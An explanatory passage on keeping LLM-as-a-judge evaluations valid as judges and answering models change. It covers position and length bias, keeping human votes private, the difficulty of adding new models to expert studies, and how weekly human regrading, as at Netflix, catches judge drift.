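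*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger judges have less position and length bias but still have some. A developer may also have trained a new judge on published human votes, which would make it appear to agree with people more than it does on new pairs. Keeping some votes private guards against this.

New answering models are a bigger problem, and AICET notes that they arrive every few weeks. Their answers may differ in style from those in the study, and more pairs may be close, so people have to vote on new pairs. This is hardest for expert studies. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes steadily less practical without repeating the whole study, because the organisers lose access to the original experts.

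Evaluators can notice such changes with little effort by having people regrade a small sample continuously. Netflix uses an LLM judge to check AI-written explanations of its recommendations and has people regrade about 300 items a week, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026). If the judge has drifted, Netflix adjusts it again, and a person must approve any change to the criteria. If the items were selected at random, 300 labels would give a weekly margin of error of up to 5.7 points, and in under three weeks Netflix would have enough labels to detect a 5-point gap.

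At 300 labels a week, covering all 24 cells would take more than a year, and several new judges would probably appear in that time. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of pairs after each update would be more practical. New human labels could then go to the cells where the judge's choices have changed, with a small random sample from the other cells in case people's preferences have changed.
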